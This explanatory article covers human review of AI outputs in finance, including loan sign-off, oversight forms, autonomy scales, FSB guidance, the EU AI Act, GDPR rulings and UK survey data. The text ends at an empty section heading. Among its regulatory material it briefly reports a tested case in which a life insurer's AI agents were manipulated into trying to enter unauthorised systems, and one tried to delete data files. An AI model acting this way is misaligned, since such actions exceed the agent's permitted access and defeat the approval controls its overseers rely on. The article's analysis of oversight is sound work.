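# Human review of AI outputs in finance where the AI has limited autonomy

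## What human review of financial AI is, and what limited autonomy means

In human review of AI outputs in finance, an employee checks an AI system's score, recommendation or draft before the firm acts on it. Lenders use this kind of review for credit decisions, and insurers use it for claims. Payment firms, investment advisers and accountants have their own versions. The review is meant to catch the system's mistakes while they are still easy to fix and to make a person accountable for the outcome.

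Autonomy is how far a system can decide and act before a person has to agree. It partly determines how much human review can achieve, because software that can send money may do harm within a second, while software that only writes memos does no harm until somebody acts on one. A system has limited autonomy when a person or a fixed rule stands between most of its outputs and their consequences.

### One loan application, step by step

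A bank loan is the standard example. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes models that analyse an applicant's income, credit history and loan purpose, predict the likelihood of default, and recommend approval or denial. A loan officer or risk manager then makes the final decision. The example below follows this sequence, but its details are invented.

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks his bank for £15,000 to buy a van. He uploads two years of tax returns, six months of bank statements and the dealer's quote. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write, copies the relevant figures into a form. A separate scoring model, fitted to the bank's past loans, uses these figures and his credit history to estimate the probability that he will default, say 4%. The language model then drafts half a page recommending that the bank approve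 the loan over five years, with reasons.

At this point the draft is a pending record in a queue and has not affected the electrician. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this write staging. The system writes only to a provisional record, and a separate step commits it to the official one. If the draft is wrong, the bank discards it and the official record doesn't change. They call the pause a checkpoint. It comes at the same step in every case, however confident the system is.

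The loan officer sees the draft, the score and the extracted figures, and on a well-designed screen she can click through to the page of the tax return that a figure came from. She can accept the recommendation, reject it, or change it, for instance by lending £12,000 instead or by correcting a figure and running the score again. She can also escalate the file to a senior colleague if the loan is above her personal limit or she has a doubt she can't settle. An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić give typical reasons for one, such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship that makes the applicant look worse on paper than he is.

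The decision takes effect when she commits it and the bank sends its offer. Until then, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. Once the electrician has signed and spent the money on a van, a mistake may mean that the bank loses the money it lent, or that he is left with a debt he can't repay.

A reviewer's power in practice depends on how many files are in her queue and what her screen shows. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. A firm therefore has to decide where in the process its reviewers sit, what they see and how they record a challenge.

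### The older practice of a second pair of eyes

Finance used this kind of safeguard long before AI. In a payments department, one clerk enters a transfer and another, under a separate login, releases it. Bankers call this "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle". When a dealer agrees a trade, someone in the back office who does not report to the dealer confirms its terms with the other side before any money moves. The second person catches slips such as an extra zero and makes fraud harder, because a thief needs an accomplice.

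Official thinking about AI agents includes almost the same practice. These agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, often by using other software. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. The report's controls include human approval or dual authorisation for an agent's transactions above a certain value. Another control is to keep agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment.

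Reviewing an AI's output differs in some ways from checking a colleague's work. A clerk who checks payments can compare each amount with an invoice, but the loan officer is partly checking a forecast, and she can't confirm from the file whether the electrician will repay. Two clerks also work at roughly the same speed, whereas a language model can fill a reviewer's queue in minutes. And a checker who is puzzled by a colleague's work can ask him what he was thinking. She can ask a language model too, but its answer is another output that may be wrong.

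The FSB's June draft guidance suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance, published in October, dropped the idea, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB now wants firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

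### What can be wrong in the file

The electrician's file could contain several kinds of error, and they differ a great deal in how easily the officer can find them.

The simplest error is a wrong figure. The form lists his income as £61,000, but that is his turnover, and the tax return shows a profit of £34,000. If the officer opens the return, she only has to compare the two numbers to find the error.

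An invented fact takes longer to catch because she has to look for support in the file and notice that there is none. Suppose the draft includes a claim that he repaid an earlier car loan without missing an instalment, but no such loan exists. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements like this, which is commonly called hallucination.

A score can be unfair even when every figure on the page is correct. The scoring model might mark down applicants from certain postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group, giving the electrician 4% when he should have got 3%. Nothing in his file would show this. A statistician has to compare scores with outcomes across thousands of files, which a reviewer can't do case by case. Inconsistency is also hard to spot in a single case. Mills notes that models may give different answers to similar questions, and an officer who sees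 one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with.

The draft also omits a monthly payment to a private lender that appears in one of the bank statements. Everything on the screen is true, so the officer will find the missing debt only if she reads the statements herself, which is the work the bank bought the system to save her.

Two measures describe how well a reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer catches. A false correction is a right output that the reviewer changes to a wrong one. Both measures are necessary because an officer who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate but make decisions worse overall. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects 30 of those, a detection rate of 60%, but also changes 19 of the 950 right ones to wrong ones. The bank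 ends up with 39 wrong decisions instead of 50, a reduction of only 22%.

Review can fail through automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking; the FSB describes it simply as overreliance. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without actually reviewing them. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. One officer may study a file carefully and still defer to the score because it looks more objective than her own judgement. Another may not trust the score at all but approve everything to meet a target of eighty files a day. More training might help the first officer but would do little for the second.

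The FSB suggests that firms check their records for rubber-stamping by investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification. It also suggests checking whether patterns in overrides point to a pervasive fault in the system. A firm can't tell from approval rates alone whether a reviewer is careful. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a careful reviewer will approve about 99 files in 100, but so will a careless one who approves almost everything. To tell them apart, the firm has to know which outputs were wrong.

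### Six forms of oversight

Approving each output is one of several ways to keep people in charge of an AI system. The FSB's consultation report lists six common forms of oversight and presents them as options for firms to choose from according to the stakes, the technology and the law. The examples in the table follow the FSB's, except for human-in-command, where the FSB names only a type of system (highly autonomous ones, such as agents).

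| Form | What people do | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every AI decision before it takes effect | An assessor approves each health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Oversee systems with the help of AI tools, while staying in control | Staff monitor and respond to alerts that an AI tool raises |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or when something calls for it | A chatbot answers routine questions, and an employee takes over when the software detects a frustrated customer |
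| Human-in-command | Set the system's purposes and limits and manage its overall impact | Managers decide that an agent may prepare payments but may not send them |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict what it can do | A firm shuts down a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against AI outputs and put errors right | A customer who suspects bias appeals against a loan denial |

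A single lender can use all six forms at once. The officer in the example is in the loop. The managers who chose the scoring model and capped the loans it may score are in command, and the electrician may be able to contest the result if he is turned down. Unlike the other forms, contestability depends on the customer, who has to suspect an error before anyone looks for it.

The distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop review matters most for what follows. A person in the loop sees every output, while a person on the loop sees a sample or whatever trips an alarm, and the quality of oversight then depends heavily on the alarm. If the system passes on only low-confidence cases, nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes. Safin and Balta describe a public body that moved from in-the-loop to on-the-loop review. Its AI sorted incoming documents and emailed each to the responsible department.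 The designers first considered having an expert confirm every item, but as the classifier became more accurate, they left that step out and sent experts only the items below a set confidence level. This is easy to defend for misdirected mail, since the recipient notices and forwards it, but a wrongly refused borrower is less likely to know about the mistake.

Writers do not use these labels uniformly. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approval typically requires human-in-the-loop review, but they classify their own bank loan scenario as human-in-command because the officer has final authority and can pause the system if she detects systematic bias. Under the FSB's definitions, approving the electrician's loan is human-in-the-loop review, while the power to suspend the model for everybody is human-in-command, and in most banks a different person would hold that power.

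### Two ways to measure autonomy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, sorts AI agents into four levels of autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) briefly describes each level, and the loan example shows how they differ.

- **Decision support.** The agent informs a human decision. It reads the electrician's documents and drafts the recommendation.
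- **Constrained execution.** The agent carries out actions within predefined rules. It might ask him for a missing bank statement, or decline any applicant under eighteen.
- **Conditional autonomy.** The agent acts, but certain actions need human approval. It could issue offers below £5,000 alone and wait for the officer above that.
- **Broad autonomy.** The agent initiates and executes actions with limited human involvement in real time. It might notice that the electrician's van is ageing, offer him a loan and pay it out.

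Only 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had agents of the last kind.

A higher step on this scale can involve more case-by-case review than a lower one. Under constrained execution, no one has to approve actions as they happen, because the safeguard is the rules that people wrote beforehand. Under conditional autonomy, the next step up, the agent has more freedom, but a person approves the actions that matter most. Human review like that in the loan example occurs mainly in decision support and at the approval points within conditional autonomy.

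Mills measures autonomy differently, by the role left to the human. His spectrum has five positions, which he illustrates mostly with a consumer's own finances. As an operator, the person uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a product's terms. As a collaborator, she works alongside it, comparing savings accounts and refining the search. As a consultant, she gives guidance while the AI leads, as when it builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for her preferences. As an approver, she authorises key steps, such as a transfer the AI has prepared. As an observer, she monitors a system that acts continuously within preset limits. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

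The five roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. According to Safin and Balta, the essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, whoever builds or deploys the system chooses its level of autonomy.

The two scales rate the electrician's loan differently, and both are right because they measure different things. The scale in the Bank of England and FCA survey measures what the AI may do in the outside world. It rates the loan as decision support, the lowest of four steps, because the AI executes nothing. Mills's spectrum measures how much of the thinking the person still does. It places the loan around consultant or approver, the third and fourth of five positions, because the AI has done nearly all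 the work and the officer mostly reacts to it. A bank can therefore truthfully describe its lending AI as having very little autonomy even when its officers do very little of the analysis.

The risks Mills lists for each role fit this reading. The operator's risks concern accuracy and appropriate reliance. For the collaborator and consultant, he adds over-reliance and weak challenge. For the approver, safety depends on how well the firm set permissions and safeguards in advance. Consent, accountability and redress become the hardest problems only for the observer, because nobody made the individual decision. A bank officer who signs off AI drafts all day faces the risks of the middle roles, even though the system can't move money.

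### Autonomy, capability and materiality

A system's autonomy is separate from its capability. A crude rule that blocks card payments above a threshold has more autonomy than a very capable model that can only write drafts. Capability has risen quickly. Mills cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. Firms did not have to widen their systems' permissions to match. Safin and Balta point out that capability still affects how much autonomy is appropriate, because a stronger model makes fewer errors, and a task that needed approval under a weaker model may be safe with monitoring alone. Someone still has to make that decision, and they need to know the model's error rate first.

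Safin and Balta also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect. They divide agency into five levels. At the lowest, a model reasons only about text it is given. Next come safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. The highest level covers actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. The same model can have different levels of agency in different departments of one bank, depending on the software it can access. In the loan example, the AI stops at the fourth level, and the officer takes the fifth-level action with a click.

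They argue that agency and autonomy constrain each other. When people supervise a system less, they have less chance to correct its errors, so it should have less reach. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can run unattended because it can't alter any official record. An agent that changes customer records may be acceptable if a person triggers each change. They consider systems with wide reach and little supervision the hardest to deploy.

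Materiality is a separate measure of how much harm a system's failure could do to the firm, its customers or the market. Kandikatla and Radeljić grade something close to it. They rate both a model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, then combine the ratings in a three-by-three grid to get the overall risk. A model with high influence is high risk if the consequence is also high, but medium risk if the consequence is low. In their bank loan example, both ratings are high because the recommendation strongly influences the loan officer and a mistake can lead to losses, penalties and breaches of fair-lending rules.

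An AI system with limited autonomy can still have high stakes. A lending model that executes nothing can shape thousands of decisions about who gets credit. Kandikatla and Radeljić judge consequences by how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could detect the error before the harm occurs. The loan officer can do little about the severity of a bad loan, but she can change the chance that somebody notices the error in time.

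## What regulators and courts require of the reviewer

Financial regulators and lawmakers describe the powers that a reviewer of AI output should have and the cases she should see. European and British data protection law also treats a sufficiently superficial review as no review. These texts set out what firms have to arrange, but they are not evidence that the arrangements work. A bank can comply with all of them and still employ reviewers who miss most errors, because hardly any of the rules require a firm to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

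### Ability, authority and incentive

In its June draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful when the people doing it have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In the electrician's case, ability means the loan officer understands what the score can predict and can open the tax return behind a figure. Authority means she can refuse a loan the system recommends without asking permission. A bank can give her the authority through a line in its lending policy, and the ability through training and a better screen.

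Giving reviewers an incentive to query files is harder. An officer with a target of eighty files a day loses time whenever she queries one, and she gets no credit for preventing a bad loan. The FSB suggests performance metrics that reward the quality of oversight decisions, but a bank cannot apply them until it knows which decisions were good, and for a five-year loan that may take years.

Under the FSB's draft, firms should also assign the monitoring of a live system to staff who did not help build it, and document who is responsible at each stage of its life. A firm that buys its AI should ask the vendor whether the product's design allows proper oversight. It should also track overrides and use them to improve both the system and the review. The draft does not mention that if many overrides are false corrections, training the model on them teaches it the reviewers' mistakes.

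For AI agents, the draft adds checkpoints at which a person would approve high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original scope and transactions above a set value. The firm would also log the agent's intermediate steps so that staff could notice, for example, an agent reading more customer records than its task needs. The FSB accepts that software may do much of the active monitoring, though the firm and its people stay accountable.

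The FSB's twelve practices are not binding. The FSB describes them as a menu, and a small firm or a low-risk use may need only some of them. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will still influence supervisors, because they pull together expectations that major financial regulators already share.

### What changed in the final guidance

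The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it still contains twelve voluntary practices, with revisions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune reports that the FSB added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively.

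A trigger based on risk can catch fraud that a value limit misses. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay suppliers up to £1,000 without approval. The agent could pay ten invoices of £900 to the same fraudster without anyone reviewing them. It could also replace a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, which moves no money until the next genuine invoice is paid. The bank would hold both for review if it required approval for new payees, changes to bank details and payments to one recipient that add up to an unusual sum.

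The drawback is that somebody has to define risk in advance. An auditor can test a single value limit in an afternoon, but a list of risky circumstances is longer and will have gaps. If the agent itself judges whether an action is risky, it may also misjudge the need for approval when it misunderstands its task. A rule in separate software avoids that problem, though it can only test for circumstances that its authors thought of.

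The removal of the "synthetic employees" guideline is relevant to how much a reviewer should trust an agent's record. A manager who has watched a clerk handle five hundred transfers correctly has some reason to trust him with an unusual one, because she knows roughly how he understands his job. An agent's record on routine transfers is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unusual one, because it may have been interpreting its goal differently all along.

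The final report also describes a case that shows the limits of approval. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who approves proposed actions can't stop an agent that acts without proposing anything. The insurer needs access controls for that, and the reviewer's approval is useful only if those controls work.

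Industry groups broadly supported the FSB's project. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists respondents ranging from the American Bankers Association to the AI Standards Lab. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, welcomed the consultation in a letter sent on 21 July (GFMA, 2026). In its own summary, it particularly praised the FSB for letting firms adapt their existing processes. In its detailed answers, which the FSB published, GFMA asked for the final report to stay principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral.

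The letter requesting proportionality went to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that she had already argued two weeks earlier for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI. The outcome was mixed for the industry. The practices stayed voluntary and proportionate, but the passages on agents became stricter, which departs from technology neutrality.

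### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, classifies systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals, as personal credit scoring does. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules on the grounds that an officer makes the final decision.

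Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
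- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These requirements are close to the FSB's list but omit incentives, so a bank could comply with the wording of both articles while paying its officers by the number of files they close.

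Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context, so a bank may be able to justify monitoring the system instead of approving each case. Many summaries overstate this as a requirement for human-in-the-loop review. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for certain remote biometric identification systems, not for credit systems. For those biometric systems, two competent people must normally verify a match before anybody acts on it.

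The EU AI Act sets an accuracy requirement for the model but not for the reviewer. Under Article 15, the provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. No article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, or requires the bank to publish the rate they achieve. The duty to keep reviewers "aware" of automation bias also sets no standard for their performance. A reviewer may learn in training that people defer to machines and still defer to them herself.

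The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027.

### When the score is already the decision

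Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits what lenders can do with scores. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

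Europe's data protection authorities said in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a firm can't avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. So, at least on paper, Article 22 still applies when a bank has an employee click "approve" on every refusal.

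In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that computes scores and sells them to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

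OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action against SCHUFA, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the rules if only the lender was treated as making a decision, because OQ could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had computed the score. SCHUFA did know, but maintained that the rules on automated decisions did not require it to give her an explanation. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether computing the score could itself be an automated decision.

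The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. It found that this decision rested solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling and no person took part. The score also met the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect on OQ. Here the Court relied on the German court's finding that the lender's action drew strongly on the score and that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

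The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it computes a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter, carry out or end a contract. A loan officer's later involvement does not change this, because her employer's habit of following the score makes the agency's calculation the decision. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring under one of the exceptions.

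The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". To show that it did not depend on a score, a lender would presumably point to its overrides and the other information its officers used. But override counts are as ambiguous as approval rates, since careful officers will rarely depart from a reliable score. The Court's test concerns the score's influence, so a lender with careful reviewers may need to record how they reached their decisions as well as how often they disagreed with the score.

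The facts of the case also limit how far the ruling reaches. SCHUFA was a separate company, and the Court reasoned in part that borrowers would otherwise lose protection because one firm scored them and another made the decision. In the electrician's case, the bank built the scoring model itself. If he lived in Germany, the more direct question would be whether the officer's review was real, which the authorities' 2018 guidelines already address.

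In February 2025 the Court held in case C-203/22 that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. A complicated formula would not be enough to explain the result, but the firm might instead show how different data would have changed it. A reviewer could use the same explanation, although the ruling concerned only what the customer was entitled to.

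### What other countries ask of the person

Some regulators outside the EU require a check of each output, but mostly for narrow tasks. In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models that treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses. A licensed firm that uses a language model for them should have a person review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. This task suits the reviewer fairly well, because an analyst can look up a company's reported profit much more easily than she can check whether a recommendation is sound.

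In August 2024, Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Monetary Authority, asked banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI. This leaves room to relax the check once a bank has evidence about the system's errors.

In the United States, some of the strictest review duties come from rules about particular documents or decisions. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers, generally requires a qualified principal to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. The rule is older than language models, but it covers advertisements they draft. In health insurance, California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and the insurer can't leave that judgement to an algorithm.

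US federal law does not generally require lenders to have a person review credit decisions, but it does require them to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons, and may not simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. A fully automated lender can comply if its software produces accurate reasons.

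Other laws define what counts as human involvement, as the GDPR guidelines do. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions, as long as the person affected can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and a firm judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British lenders have more freedom to automate than lenders in the EU, but adding a token reviewer still doesn't exempt a decision from the rules.

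Businesses must follow California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making from January 2027. Under these rules, a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to lending in principle, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

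Other rules cover the model as a whole. Under these, the reviewer is a specialist, the validator, who tests the model before and during use. US bank regulators called this "effective challenge" in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. It depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence, and the FSB now asks for much the same in people who oversee AI. In the loan example, the validator would be responsible for finding a bias against certain postcodes.

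The US agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly. At an American bank, the guidance would cover the model that produced the electrician's 4% score, but not the language model that copied his income and wrote the recommendation. That language model reported his turnover as income and invented the car loan. Banks still have to manage such risks under their general duty to operate safely, but they have less detailed guidance on how.

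The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) covers both conventional models and AI in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate capital. The PRA counts overrides of model outputs among "post-model adjustments", which banks must document, justify and review. It therefore treats human judgement as both a control on the model and a source of error that needs its own control.

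Guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 would make the amount of human involvement part of an AI system's risk rating. Financial firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, which increases with the AI's autonomy. Any rating of this type can be too low if the human review is ineffective. If a firm lowers a system's rating because an officer reviews the output, but the officer approves everything, the system gets lighter controls without a working safeguard.

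The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together market regulators, issued guidance for brokers and asset managers in 2021. It calls for designated senior managers to take responsibility for AI, and for compliance and risk staff who understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them. The FSB's draft cites IOSCO work on AI from 2025 and 2026.

### Who answers for a missed error

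Naming a reviewer settles who was supposed to catch a mistake, but not whether it is fair or useful to blame her. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often misattribute responsibility for an automated system's failure to a human who had little control over it. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

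One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually with confusing information. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them with little recent practice at flying this way. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots. Elish accepts that operators make errors, and her argument is about how much of an accident those errors should be used to explain.

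The loan officer is in a similar position. The bank chose the model, designed the screen, set the target of eighty files and gave her a summary instead of the bank statements. When she misses the electrician's private debt, her name is beside the approval, so the loss is easy to attribute to her, and the managers who arranged the work may conclude that she needs more training.

After surveying 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safer than they are. He proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in advance and show evidence that the planned oversight works. Green wrote about public bodies, where citizens usually can't go elsewhere. Borrowers can sometimes try another bank, but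 much of his argument also applies to lending, particularly where lenders all buy scores from the same agency.

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible because decisions had passed through committees and executives could say they had not known. Parliament responded by making senior managers personally accountable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally, but it must show that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

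Regulators have already applied the regime to a technology failure. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank managed and supervised the supplier responsible for the move properly. Abarca was an executive with the power to ask for better evidence before the bank went ahead, rather than a technician who had overlooked a fault.

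This partly answers Elish, since the senior manager controls the staffing, the targets and the choice of system. The regime also gives ordinary staff some protection. Its conduct rules require most employees of a British financial firm, including the loan officer, to act with due skill, care and diligence. But under the FCA's guidance, an employee breaches the rules only if she is personally culpable, meaning that she acted deliberately or fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances. For the loan officer, those circumstances include having to review eighty files a day on a screen that hides the bank statements.

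Officials seem to be moving the same way. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. This would relieve the reviewer of some blame but also make it easier for firms to remove her. Where a reviewer does catch errors, customers lose that protection when she goes, even if the firm can clearly name the executive responsible.

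Rules that hold senior managers accountable can also be met only on paper. A manager who must show that she took reasonable steps can point to a policy, a training course and a reviewer's name on every file. If the regulator accepts these, the regime rewards the appearance of review, and the reviewing officer again takes the blame for errors she had little control over. The regime discourages this only if the regulator asks the manager how many errors her reviewers catch, and few firms could answer without collecting new data.

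## What surveys of firms show about autonomy and controls

Few firms know how many errors their reviewers catch, but many will describe how much autonomy they give AI systems and what controls they use. The most detailed recent survey is the one the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. It shows that British financial firms have adopted AI agents quickly, but very few let an agent act with little human involvement. Other surveys seem to show much more autonomy, mostly because they define it differently.

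### What British firms let their agents do

The survey was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon. The regulators heard from 196 firms, 105 of which completed a longer questionnaire that included the questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 (about 84 firms) had deployed agents and that another 14% planned to within a year.

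The survey sorted agents into four levels of autonomy. It found that 80% of firms used agents for decision support, including nearly every firm that had agents. Another level, agents that act within predefined rules, was used by 46% of firms, while 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The figures add up to more than 100% because a firm can use agents at several levels.

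The 2% figure represents two of the 105 firms. Even if the regulators had drawn the 105 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Broad autonomy is therefore rare, but the figure is too imprecise to show a trend, since one more firm would raise it by half.

The 80% is also uncertain because 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the questions about agents. If none of those 91 used agents, the share across all 196 would be 43%. The true share is probably higher, since 86% of the firms that responded used AI of some kind.

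Firms use the agents mostly for internal work. Tools for office productivity and coding were the most common. 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. A bank that let an agent approve the electrician's loan, which would be a customer outcome, would be in this small minority.

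JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI systems, because conventional algorithms have executed orders without case-by-case approval for decades.

The figures for agents also exclude older automation, such as fraud models that block card payments without prior approval, so a bank with no broadly autonomous agents may still run software that makes millions of decisions without human review.

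### Sign-off is common, but monitoring is not

More than nine in ten firms in the British survey reported using human sign-off as a control, and 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half monitored their systems once they were live, and a similar share reviewed them periodically.

Sign-off and monitoring catch different errors. Suppose an update to the bank's language model makes it confuse turnover with profit more often. The loan officer may catch the mistake in the electrician's file, correct it and assume it was a one-off. Someone comparing the extracted figures with tax returns across several hundred files would notice that the error rate had doubled. Without that monitoring, the bank relies on officers to catch the error in every new file without being warned to look for it.

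Some firms have told the Bank of England that they want to rely less on individual approval. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at meetings in February suggested that firms should put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what AI systems do. They also thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The survey results suggest that many firms are not ready for this change. If a firm without live monitoring removed its reviewers, it might not notice errors until customers complained.

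The regulators also found that firms most often track user feedback (85%), compared with 39% for customer impact and 34% for risk metrics. If the users are mainly employees, their feedback will tend to cover the errors they noticed. The loan officer can report a tax return that the software misread, but not the private debt that she missed. Tracking customer impact could reveal missed errors, for instance if self-employed borrowers with AI-drafted files fell behind on their payments unusually often.

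The sign-off figure counts firms, so it does not measure the share of AI outputs that a person approves. One bank might require approval for every loan recommendation and another only for a few large loans, but both could report using human sign-off.

### Systems that the firm did not build

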